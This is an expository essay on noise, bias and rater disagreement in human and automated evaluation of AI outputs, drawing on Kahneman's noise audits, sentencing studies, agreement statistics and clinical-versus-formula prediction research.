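# Noise and disagreement in human evaluation of AI outputs, and what they cost

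## What noise in human evaluation is and how it is measured

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe to show to a user, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train models, compare them and help decide what to release. But different people score the same answer differently, and the same person may score it differently a week later. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, a book about doctors, judges and other professionals, call this noise and define it as "variability in judgments that should be identical".

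In MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of AI answers, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer used 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors, and the other used 53 words to say that it depends on the person. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this pair among the cases where annotators disagreed, and attributes the disagreement to length. If two reviewers judged the long answer by itself, one could find it thorough and the other could find it a simple reply buried under headings, without either making an identifiable mistake.

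Paying people to judge AI outputs is expensive, so developers often use an automated grader, a program that scores the outputs. Today this is usually a language model with a scoring prompt. *MAWILE* (2026), which describes a workbench for inspecting such graders, divides a grader into five parts: the model with its settings, the prompt, the rubric (written criteria for earning or losing credit), the code that turns the model's raw reply into a verdict, and the set of possible verdicts. A fixed automated grader is one whose model version, prompt and settings stay constant. Its verdicts on the same item can still vary, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance. *MAWILE* therefore runs the grader several times on every item before testing anything else, to measure how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

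When an output has no automated grader, or none that people trust, it usually goes to a human rater, who may be a crowd worker, a medical specialist or an in-house reviewer. This is called human fallback. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise*, Vasant Dhar, who teaches business and data science at New York University, described the ideal version, in which a machine would detect that it had reached the limit of its competence and let a person take over. He also said it is hard to tell the real edge cases from the rest.

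When instructions leave a judgment open, the rater has discretion, the freedom to decide which considerations count and how much. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, cannot concentrate and asks why. Three sensible principles conflict here: be accurate about medical matters, refer people to experts, and do not make the patient anxious. An annotator who ranks accuracy first may prefer a reply that names depression, diabetes or a brain tumour as possible causes, while one who ranks calm first may prefer a reply that tells the user to relax and get some sleep. The paper takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the point that principles, unlike rules, have weight, so someone has to weigh them. If the instructions don't rank the principles, each rater must. A language model used as a grader must do so too, though it may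 exercise this discretion more or less consistently than people do.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Variation in judgements counts as noise only if it is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the concept applies mainly to an organisation that makes judgements and wants to speak with one voice. Disagreement among film reviewers, for example, is not noise in this sense, because nobody wants them all to be identical.

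*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) draws a similar line for data labelling. Lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrators' errors produce noise, which obscures a true label. Where raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience to do the task at all, their disagreement is signal, and researchers should record it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by its source (the data, the task or the annotator) and by whether it is systematic or random. This second distinction does not separate signal from noise, because systematic variation can also be unwanted. A rater who always takes a point off is systematic, but an organisation that needs a single standard does not want the point taken off. Whether variation counts as noise depends on what the verdict is for. The split over the necklace is useful to a developer who wants to know how many users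 like long answers, but unhelpful to one who needs a single ruling on how long answers should be.

Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, in one direction, measured against a stated standard such as an answer key or the verdict of an expert panel. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the book's distinction between predictions, which one can at least imagine checking against a true value, and evaluations, which have no true value. An evaluation can therefore be biased only relative to a standard that somebody has adopted.

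Noise is easier to measure. As Kahneman explained to Nesterak, one gives the same case to several people who do interchangeable work, has them answer independently, and looks at how much their answers vary. This exercise, which he calls a noise audit, requires no correct answer. It does require several judgements, because noise is variation among them, whereas bias can sometimes be recognised in a single decision.

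The two combine in a simple way. Suppose a panel has fixed the right score for an answer at 6 out of 10, and four raters give it 5, 7, 8 and 8. Their errors are −1, +1, +2 and +2. The average error is +1, and that is the bias. Around this average the errors deviate by −2, 0, +1 and +1. Squaring these deviations and averaging them gives (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, which is the noise squared, so the noise itself (the standard deviation) is about 1.2 points. The mean squared error, computed straight from the four errors, is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4 = 2.5. And 1² + 1.5 = 2.5:

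mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This holds for any set of errors. Each error is the bias plus a deviation, so its square is bias² plus deviation² plus a cross term, twice the bias times the deviation. The deviations average to zero, so the cross term drops out when the squares are averaged. Dhar compares the result to a right triangle, with bias and noise as the two shorter sides.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) applies the equation to radiotherapy, where doctors draw outlines around tumours. It is bias if all the doctors draw the outline too small in the same place, and noise if some draw it too large and others too small. Even if the noisy outlines are correct on average, that does not help the patients. Similarly, when a reviewer wrongly passes one answer and wrongly fails another, the errors cancel out in the pass rate, but both verdicts are still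 wrong.

The equation squares errors, so it treats an error of two points as four times as bad as an error of one. It also does not apply to two-way verdicts such as pass or fail. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), which studies how well automatic scores predict which of two text-generating systems people prefer, uses a different decomposition for such choices, in which variance can raise or lower the error. Making pass-or-fail judgements more uniform helps only where the typical judgement is right. For example, if the correct verdict on an answer is "fail" and each rater says "fail" with a probability of 80%, always returning the majority's verdict would remove the remaining 20% of errors. If each rater says "fail" with a probability of only 40%, always returning the majority's verdict would be wrong every time, while individual raters would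 be right 40% of the time.

### Level, pattern and occasion

Noise has different components that call for different remedies. The table below uses invented scores from three raters, who each scored the same four answers out of 10 twice, a week apart. Each entry is the average of a rater's two scores for an answer.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
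| Rater X | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater Y | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater Z | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Answer's mean | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Rater X scores harshly and rater Z scores generously. A rater's severity is how harshly they score on average, and level noise is the variation in severity between raters. The raters' means differ from the overall mean of 5 by −1, 0 and +1, so level noise squared is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

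Pattern noise is the difference between raters in how they respond to particular cases, after accounting for severity. Answer 1 averages 7, and X usually scores a point below average, so we would expect a 6 from X, but X gave it a 7. We would expect a 7 from Y, who gave it a 5. Across the twelve ratings, the squared differences between actual and expected scores average exactly 1. Pattern noise can be present even when raters give the same score. All three gave Answer 3 a 4, though based on severity alone X, Y and Z should have given it 3, 4 and 5. Their scores matched because X rated it a point higher than expected and Z a point lower.

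Occasion noise is the difference between one rater's judgements of the same case at different moments. Suppose that in six of the twelve cells the two sittings fell one point either side of the average, and that in the other six they were the same. Occasion noise squared is then 0.5. The squares add up, 0.67 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.17, for a total noise of about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. (This arithmetic treats the raters and sittings as the whole population. With a sample, an average of two sittings still carries some occasion noise, and a statistician would subtract it before reporting the pattern noise.)

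Kahneman and colleagues group these parts slightly differently. Their book, as Wahid and colleagues describe it, divides noise into level and pattern noise, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and calls the lasting remainder stable pattern noise. Here, pattern noise means only the lasting part. Dlugos and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable pattern noise and occasion noise with a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, because he once missed a diagnosis in a farmer. This is stable pattern noise. If the same doctor tells the last patient of a late-running clinic that the pain is only a muscle strain, that is occasion noise. The two can't be distinguished when each person judges each case only once, as in many datasets of ratings.

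Dhar raises the objection that pattern noise may be a person's ability to fit a judgement to the particulars of a case rather than noise, and replies that it still adds uncertainty to the outcome. The reply is true but does not fully answer the objection. Rater Y's low score for answer 1 may reflect a private dislike of bullet points, or a factual error that X and Z overlooked. The calculation gives −2 in both cases, so someone has to reread the answer to find out which explanation is right.

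Researchers who audit AI data also have to separate differences between raters from differences between cases. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) arrange the labels in a matrix of annotators by questions and define level noise, as above, as the standard deviation of the annotators' means. Their first formula for pattern noise is the standard deviation of the questions' means, but they point out that it can report noise when annotators fully agree. If every annotator labels the same 60 of 100 statements plausible and the other 40 implausible, the formula returns 0.49. They propose a corrected version that returns zero in this case. Grading is supposed to detect differences between good and bad answers, so those differences have to be removed from the total variation before the rest is called noise.

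A more elaborate way of isolating severity comes from educational testing. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a Rasch model on ratings of social-media comments, where raters answer ten questions about how hateful each comment is. The model gives the log-odds that a rater picks one response over the next milder one as

θ − δ − α − τ

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater and τ a threshold belonging to the response. In this setting a severe rater is one who needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful. Since the model estimates α separately for each rater, language models and people can sit on one scale of severity. The terms only add, however, so the basic model has no place for a rater who is harsh on one kind of comment and mild on another. Sachdeva and Boudol add further terms to look for that.

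Drift is a lasting change over time in the standard that a rater, a group of raters or a grader applies. It differs from occasion noise, which scatters a rater's scores around a fixed standard. If raters X, Y and Z all become one point more lenient between January and June, level, pattern and occasion noise within each month can stay the same, and the change appears only when someone compares June's scores with January's. For that comparison to be fair, raters have to score anchor items, which are unchanged cases repeated at intervals.

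### Statistics of agreement

The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two judgements match. Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 answers. Both accept 40, both reject 30, the first alone accepts 20 and the second alone accepts 10. They agree on 70 of the 100 answers, so their agreement rate is 70%.

Some of that agreement would arise without any skill. The first rater accepts 60% of the answers and the second 50%, so if they chose labels at random with those frequencies they would both accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and both reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, and agree on half. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure for two raters, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

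κ = (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance.

Raw agreement can be high while kappa is low. Suppose two reviewers check 100 answers for safety, and nearly all the answers are harmless. Both pass 90, both fail 2, and each fails 4 that the other passes. They agree on 92%. But each passes 94%, so chance alone would give 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% agreement, and kappa is (0.920 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. This is partly a defect of kappa, because it compares the reviewers with hypothetical raters who label at random, which nobody does. But the low value also reflects real disagreement about which answers are unsafe. Of the ten answers that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only two. A manager can use the 92% to estimate how often a second opinion would change a verdict, but not to judge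 whether the reviewers recognise the same dangers.

On a scale with more than two steps, unweighted kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller gaps less. In the quadratic version, which Zhang and colleagues report for their preference data, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so a one-step gap is penalized a sixteenth as much as a four-step gap.

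Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and works with labels, ranks or numbers. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pooling all the raters' labels. In the first example, the two raters gave 110 acceptances and 90 rejections in total, and two labels drawn at random from those 200 would differ 49.7% of the time. The raters differed on 30% of the answers, so alpha is 1 − 0.300/0.497, again about 0.40. The two measures differ more when raters use the labels at very different rates.

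None of these statistics shows that the raters are measuring the right thing. In an example from Sachdeva and Boudol, nine language models rated whether comments called for violence, and alpha was 0.758, which many researchers would be happy with. But the scale was not working properly, because the thresholds between its response options were out of order. Each stronger response should have a higher threshold than the one before it.

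The usual summary for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between the cases. In the table of three raters, the answers' means lie +2, +1, −1 and −2 from the overall mean, so their variance is 2.5. The noise variance was 2.17, so the intraclass correlation of a single score is 2.5/(2.5 + 2.17), or 0.54. If the goal is only to rank the answers, and the same rater scores all of them, the rater's severity doesn't affect the ranking and can be left out. This raises the correlation to 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5), about 0.63. Published papers do not always make clear which version they used.

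The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the same three raters score four answers of nearly equal quality, with a variance of 0.5 between the answers, the correlation falls to 0.19 even though the raters are just as careful. As models improve and their answers cluster near the top of the scale, raters may seem much less reliable for this reason alone.

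The variance components that go into the ratio are often more informative than the ratio itself. They are the amounts of variance that belong to the cases, to the raters, to the combination of rater and case, and so on. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, estimates them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students, all scored by two human raters and seven language models. The design has seven components: students, tasks, raters, the three pairings of these, and a final one that mixes the three-way combination with everything unexplained. A second step, the decision study, uses the components to estimate how reliable the scores would be with more raters or tasks.

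Components also separate variation in a model's answers to the same question from variation in a grader's scores for the same answer, which people who test AI systems easily confuse. Only the variation in scores for the same answer is noise in evaluation. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of answers from each model and had each set graded three times. The spread between sets of answers was roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times the spread between gradings, so extra money would be better spent on collecting more answers than on grading the same ones again.

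### From agreement to accuracy

If two raters agree on 71% of cases, how often is each of them right? Without an answer key the question looks hopeless, but under strong assumptions it has an exact answer. Suppose that every case is a two-way choice with one correct verdict, that each rater is right with the same probability p on every case, whichever verdict is correct, and that the raters err independently. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², because with two options two wrong verdicts are the same verdict. So the agreement rate is

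A = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying out gives 2p² − 2p + 1 = A, and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

For A = 0.71, the square root of 0.42 is about 0.65, so p is about 0.82. Accuracy is 72% when agreement is 60%, 89% when agreement is 80%, and 95% when agreement is 90%. Each rater is more accurate than the agreement rate suggests, because only one of the two has to be wrong for them to disagree. The equation has a second solution, 1 − p, which is 18% for A = 0.71. Agreement alone does not distinguish two raters who are usually right from two who are usually wrong, so one has to rule out the second case on other grounds.

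Each assumption can fail, and the failures mostly push the same way.

The weakest assumption is that raters make errors independently. They share a culture, a set of instructions and a tendency to trust confident prose, so a fluent falsehood may fool both of them, and their shared error then counts as agreement. If the correlation between one rater being right and the other being right is 0.3, an agreement rate of 71% corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%, compared with about 82% if their errors were independent.

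Errors need not be symmetric either. If raters recognise 95% of good answers as good but only 60% of bad answers as bad, and the pool has equal numbers of each, they agree on about 71% of cases and are right on 77.5%. The formula would give an accuracy of nearly 83%.

Unequal difficulty makes the formula overstate accuracy even more. If half the cases are so easy that everyone gets them right, and raters toss a coin on the other half, they agree on 75% of cases and are right on 75%, but the formula returns 85%. This matters a good deal for human fallback, which tends to send raters the difficult cases. An accuracy estimated from agreement on ordinary cases would overstate how well raters do on the cases they actually receive.

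When the raters differ in skill, the formula instead slightly underestimates their average accuracy. If one rater is right 95% of the time and the other 73%, they also agree on about 71% of cases. Their average accuracy is 84%, and the formula gives 82%.

The necklace example violates a more basic assumption, that a correct verdict exists. If one reviewer likes detail and another likes brevity, neither can be called accurate or inaccurate, so the 82% doesn't measure anything. For factual questions, the 82% is best read as close to an upper limit.

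### The argument

With these terms, we can state exactly why someone might hesitate to send a case to a human rater. The argument has six premises.

1. Verdicts vary a great deal with the rater and the moment.
2. Most of that variation is unwanted.
3. A fixed automated grader varies less.
4. It does not pay for this with greater bias.
5. The variation harms the uses that people make of the verdicts.
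6. Procedures such as rubrics, training and averaging do not remove it cheaply.

If all six hold, human discretion adds noise, and anyone who relies on it should weigh that noise against its benefits. For instance, a rater may notice a fault that no written criterion mentions.

Zhang and colleagues dispute the second premise. They conclude from the preference data that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual taste, not error. If this holds for grading in general, much of the disagreement counted as a loss is information about what different people want.

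Enthusiasts for automation are most likely to overlook the premise about bias. A grader that gives every answer a 6 has no noise but is useless. The four raters in the example had a mean squared error of 2.5, so a noiseless grader would do better only if its bias were below the square root of 2.5, about 1.6 points. Sunstein (2022) subtitled *Governing by Algorithm?*, his article on government agencies, "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias". He qualified the claim about bias because he accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination that is already in their inputs or in what they have to predict. A language model that learned from raters' preferences could likewise reproduce any bias those raters shared.

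Whether the variation does harm depends on the use. An average over thousands of verdicts can be reliable despite a lot of scatter that would be unacceptable in a single decision about whether a particular answer is dangerous. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise cannot be eliminated wherever people use judgement, but that a disciplined process can reduce it while leaving the judgement to them. If such a process costs little, the argument fails at its last premise, even if the other five are true.

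## What studies of professional judgement found

The best-known evidence that judgements depend heavily on who makes them comes from studies of insurance offices and courtrooms. These studies supplied the usual method for measuring noise and most of the arguments about whether professionals should have less discretion, though none of them involved rating AI outputs.

### Noise audits in finance and insurance

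A customer of a financial firm once sent the same application to two of its offices by mistake, got two very different quotes and took the business elsewhere. A noise audit deliberately gives the same case to different professionals to see how much their judgements differ. *How to Overcome the High, Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Decision Making* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits at two financial firms, with about 70 professionals in one and 50 in the other. Managers wrote realistic case files, and each participant spent about half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. To keep participants from discussing the cases, the organisers had everyone work on the same day and did not reveal that they were studying reliability.

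For each case they calculated a noise index. If two employees value a case at $600 and $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, so the index for that pair is 50%. The index for the case is the average over all pairs of employees. Executives at the two firms had expected 5% to 10%. The results averaged 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, and no case was below 34%. Among people with at least five years on the job, the figures were 46% and 62%, so experience made almost no difference.

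The book *Noise* reports a similar audit at an insurance company, where the median difference between the premiums set by two underwriters was 55%. According to the book, as quoted in Kling's review for Econlib, 828 executives from various industries were asked how much variation they would expect, and their median answer was 10%. If two premiums average $10,000, a 10% difference means $9,500 and $10,500, while a 55% difference means $7,250 and $12,750.

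Published accounts of the insurance results do not quite match. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the book's figure for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, as 43%. But in a 2018 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman gave 50% for underwriters and 58% for the people who assess claims, making them the noisier group instead of the quieter one. Some of the gap may arise because one account uses averages and the other medians. Every version is several times what the executives expected, so the main finding holds, but the 55% describes one anonymous company's staff and cases, not expert judgement in general.

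An audit measures how much judgements vary, but the cost of that variation has to be estimated separately. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues asked executives at one organisation to suppose that the best valuation of a case was $100,000, and to estimate the loss if an employee said $115,000 or $85,000 instead. The executives' estimates added up to billions of dollars over a year's cases.

### Judges and identical defendants

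Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) ran the best-known sentencing study, a survey of American federal judges reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Interviewers visited 264 judges in their chambers in the autumn of 1979, and the analysis of sentences covers 208 of them. Each judge read the same sixteen cards, which described bank robberies and frauds, and chose a sentence for each. Each card gave seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record and the sum involved. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, put the average gap between two randomly chosen judges sentencing the same case at about 3.5 years.

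Clancy and colleagues also divided up the variance in the sentences:

| Source of variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judges' overall severity | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions | 34% | 44% | 58% |
| Part of the interactions that pairs a judge with a feature of the case | 22.8% | 24.9% | 46.3% |

Less than half of the variance in prison time came from what the offender had done. The sums of squares in the paper imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 years in the judges' own average sentences. The researchers gave every fact on the cards one of two extreme values (no prior arrests or twelve, under $1,000 or over $100,000), which probably made the judges look more consistent than they are. If the cases resembled one another more closely, differences between them would account for a smaller share of the variance.

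Much of the disagreement had reasons behind it. Interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. A majority chose the same goal in only four of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than judges who wanted to rehabilitate him. The judges named the goal after fixing the sentence, so some of them may have been rationalising. Still, the law recognised several goals without ranking them, so each judge had to decide which mattered most, much as the annotators had to weigh medical accuracy against a tired user's peace of mind.

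An earlier study gives reason to doubt that settling the disputed points would bring the sentences closer together. Horan's *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* recounts that in 1974 researchers gave 50 judges identical hypothetical cases, and the sentences for the same heroin dealer ranged from one to ten years. The Federal Judicial Center's report on that study found that the judges disagreed about particular issues, but that these disagreements had no noticeable effect on the extent of the disparity.

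### Which component is largest

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think that pattern noise usually exceeds level noise. Econlib quotes them calling noise "mostly a product not of level differences but of interactions", and slides on the subject at the National Academies describe pattern noise, without qualification, as the biggest of the three types. In *Noise*, they present the ranking as tentative and expect exceptions, such as asylum decisions, where they suspect that differences in severity dominate.

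The sentencing survey only partly supports them. For prison time, severity accounts for 21% of the variance and the judges' differing reactions to features of the case account for at least 22.8%, which is nearly equal. For supervised time, severity accounts for 55%, clearly more than pattern noise even if every interaction is counted as pattern noise. The same judges answered both questions about the same cards, so the ranking can depend on which question is asked.

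Clancy and colleagues did not ask any judge to sentence the same case twice, so occasion noise can't be separated from the interactions in their results. The book treats occasion noise as usually the smallest component, but some evidence cited by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues suggests that it can be large. Software developers who estimated the same task on two different days gave figures that differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. If both readings were equally noisy, about 39% of the variance in a pathologist's scores was occasion noise. Anyone who needs to know which component matters in a particular task will have to measure the components in that task.

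### Formulas against clinicians

If people are this inconsistent, a fixed rule might be more accurate than they are, even if it is cruder. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were at least as accurate in every study, counting as a tie one that Meehl at first scored in the clinicians' favour. The clinicians always had the data used in the formula, and in several studies they had other information too.

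Later reviews also favoured formulas, by a modest margin. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues count ties as victories for the formula because it is cheaper. That is fair when the inputs already exist as numbers, but less fair when somebody has to read the whole case to produce them.

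In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found that a formula built to imitate a judge can be more accurate than the judge. He used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the questionnaire's eleven scales, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The typical formula's predictions correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's ratings.

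To see how this can happen, think of a rating as the product of a policy (the weight that a psychologist usually gives to each scale) plus whatever boredom, fatigue or distraction adds on the day. The second part has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only dilute the correlation with the truth. The formula keeps the policy and drops everything else. Unfortunately "everything else" also includes any good hunches that a linear formula cannot express, so there is a loss to set against the gain. Goldberg used an equation from earlier research on judgement to compare the two:

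r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

r(model) = G·Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C is the correlation between their errors, so it measures whether the judge's departures from the second formula make the ratings more accurate.

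For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. Removing the scatter in the psychologist's judgements raised the formula's accuracy by 0.68 × 0.46 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.07, but it also lost about 0.05 (0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64) by leaving out the psychologist's hunches. The psychologist's departures from the formula were slightly better than chance, but C would have had to be about 0.13 for the psychologist to match the formula's accuracy.

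The formula loses its advantage when the judge is already consistent, because there is little scatter to remove. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, Rₛ rose to 0.89 and C to 0.13. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and the formula fitted to those ratings correlated 0.33. Consistency also doesn't help if a judge's weights point the wrong way, because a formula that always applies them will be wrong more reliably than the judge was.

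Imitation also leaves much of the noise between people in place. Each psychologist's formula reproduces that psychologist's average rating, so it keeps any harshness or leniency, and the formulas still differ in their weights. The best of the 29 formulas correlated 0.43 with the diagnoses and the worst 0.16. An organisation that replaced each employee with such a formula would remove occasion noise but still have a separate standard for each employee.

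Consistency may not fully explain why formulas succeed. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, presented evidence that formulas beat clinical intuition even when all their weights are equal. Such a formula doesn't use the experts' own weights, so those weights cannot have been very useful. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues therefore recommend choosing six to eight variables that obviously matter, deciding by common sense whether each counts for or against, and weighting them equally.

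### The case for discretion

In all these comparisons, somebody chose the formula's inputs beforehand. A formula for loan defaults can't use a fact that nobody thought to include, but a loan officer who discovers the fact can. TRAC, a research centre that analyses American court records, makes this argument about judges in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. It states that no set of rules can replace a judge's individual assessment, though it also wants similar cases to end in similar sentences.

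Goldberg's low value of C does not refute this, because his psychologists saw the same questionnaire scores as the formula and had no chance to notice anything unforeseen. Kahneman and his coauthors accept the point to some extent, since they would let managers overrule an algorithm in clear-cut cases. But people will disagree about which cases are clear-cut, so allowing overrides brings back some noise.

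A second objection is that some of the measured noise comes from the test itself. If a card gives seven facts about a robber, each judge has to imagine the rest, and two judges who imagine different men may sentence them differently without disagreeing about anything. With a full file, their sentences might be closer. Clancy and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, but replied that other studies had found that people who make sentencing and parole decisions rely on no more than about five factors. They asked readers to treat their figures as indications of disagreement, not precise measures. Kahneman and colleagues go further and say that noise in real courtrooms is "surely only worse", because real cases are more complex. That may be true, since a longer file also gives judges more to disagree about, but the survey cannot show it.

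Evidence from real courts has the opposite weakness, because no two real cases are identical and statistical adjustment cannot fully separate noise from details that the records omit. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations Documented In Federal Sentencing* covered more than 370,000 cases and found that judges in the same district often gave very different typical sentences for similar crimes. The University of Cambridge describes work by Uhl, a doctoral student who avoided both weaknesses by using Poland's judicial examination, in which several hundred people sentence the same detailed case under real pressure. Designs like his can test the claim about richer files, which studies using short cards cannot.

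The sharpest criticism is of the book's error equation. Under this equation, mean squared error falls if everyone in an insurance firm moves to the average premium, even when that average is wrong. A reviewer in Prospect notes that, by the book's own account, the equation does not apply to evaluative judgements, which have no true value, and errors in one direction often do more harm than errors in the other. The reviewer asks how much of the argument still applies to sentencing, which looks like an evaluative judgement, and suggests that a spread of opinions may sometimes be safer than agreement on a mistake.

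Convergence is not harmful merely because overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Suppose a lift can carry 1,000 kg, and four engineers put its limit at 900, 950, 1,050 and 1,300 kg. If each kilogram of overestimate does ten units of harm and each kilogram of underestimate does one, the engineers' errors do 100, 50, 500 and 3,000 units, an average of 912.5. If all four adopted their average estimate of 1,050 kg, the average harm would fall to 500. Moving everyone to the average can't raise the average harm as long as each further kilogram of error does at least as much harm as the last. But if any overestimate brings the lift down, two of the four engineers were safe before convergence and none is afterwards. The reviewer is therefore right about decisions with a threshold, such as whether an answer is safe to release.

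For evaluative judgements, Kahneman's best reply is about fairness and doesn't depend on the equation. If courts are meant to act as a single institution, a sentence should reflect the crime and not the judge who happened to hear it, as Kahneman put it in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. The variation is therefore unfair even if nobody can say which sentence was correct, though this doesn't show that making sentences uniform would make them better.

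*Noise* has a chapter on the drawbacks of reducing noise. In a review, Mishra picks out several, including the expense, the new errors a remedy can introduce, and the loss of dignity and morale when people feel processed by a procedure. *Noise* generally answers that a bad remedy is a reason to look for another one. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein grant that algorithms can be impractical, learn bias from their data, and disappoint people who expect a fair hearing from a human. In such cases they suggest guidelines that narrow discretion without abolishing it, or averaging several independent judgements.

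A further chapter compares rules with standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what counts, while a standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves that to whoever applies it. The book does not recommend rules everywhere, because they reduce flexibility and can prevent individual judges from using what they know. Kling sees an unresolved tension in the book's advice to choose open-minded people with good judgement and also bind them with tighter guidelines, which may drive such people away or stop them from using the judgement they were chosen for.

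### From professions to AI outputs

The same audit is easy to apply to ratings of AI answers, since raters, like underwriters, often get their cases by chance. The objection about missing information is weaker here, because raters usually see the complete answer, whereas the judges had a summary of a crime. Raters may still have to guess who asked the question and why.

Raters of AI outputs probably also learn under conditions similar to those of most professionals. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues argue that chess masters and drivers agree so well because they practise with quick, clear feedback, which most professionals lack. A rater who submits scores and never hears how the answer worked out for the user lacks it too. Experience would then increase confidence without producing agreement, as it seems to have done in the two financial firms.

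These percentages don't carry over to ratings of AI outputs on a five-point scale. Dollars and years have a true zero and no fixed maximum, while a five-point scale starts at an arbitrary number and stops at a fixed one. Scores of 4 and 5 give a noise index of 22%, but if the scale is relabelled 0 to 4, the same two opinions become 3 and 4 and the index rises to 29%. The 55% figure therefore doesn't predict how much raters of AI outputs will differ, and a lower figure for them isn't reassuring.

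The formulas' record against clinicians is weaker evidence for automated grading than it may look. The formulas took inputs that someone had already turned into numbers, and they always returned the same result for the same inputs. A language model that grades an essay reads the text itself, and its verdict can change from one run to the next. Researchers could also check both clinicians and formulas against a diagnosis or a later outcome, but many judgements of AI answers can't be checked that way. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues warn that even a simple algorithm needs monitoring in case the mix of cases changes, and the mix of AI outputs changes whenever a developer releases a new model.

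Variation between raters can be an advantage. Kahneman told Cowen, in an interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, that noise is useful when a selection process follows it, as in evolution. A team that asks ten people to look for dangerous behaviour in a model, then checks their findings and keeps every real fault, benefits when they look in different places. If each of the ten instead approves or rejects a tenth of the outputs, no later step corrects the differences between them.

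## How much raters of AI outputs disagree, and which disagreement is error

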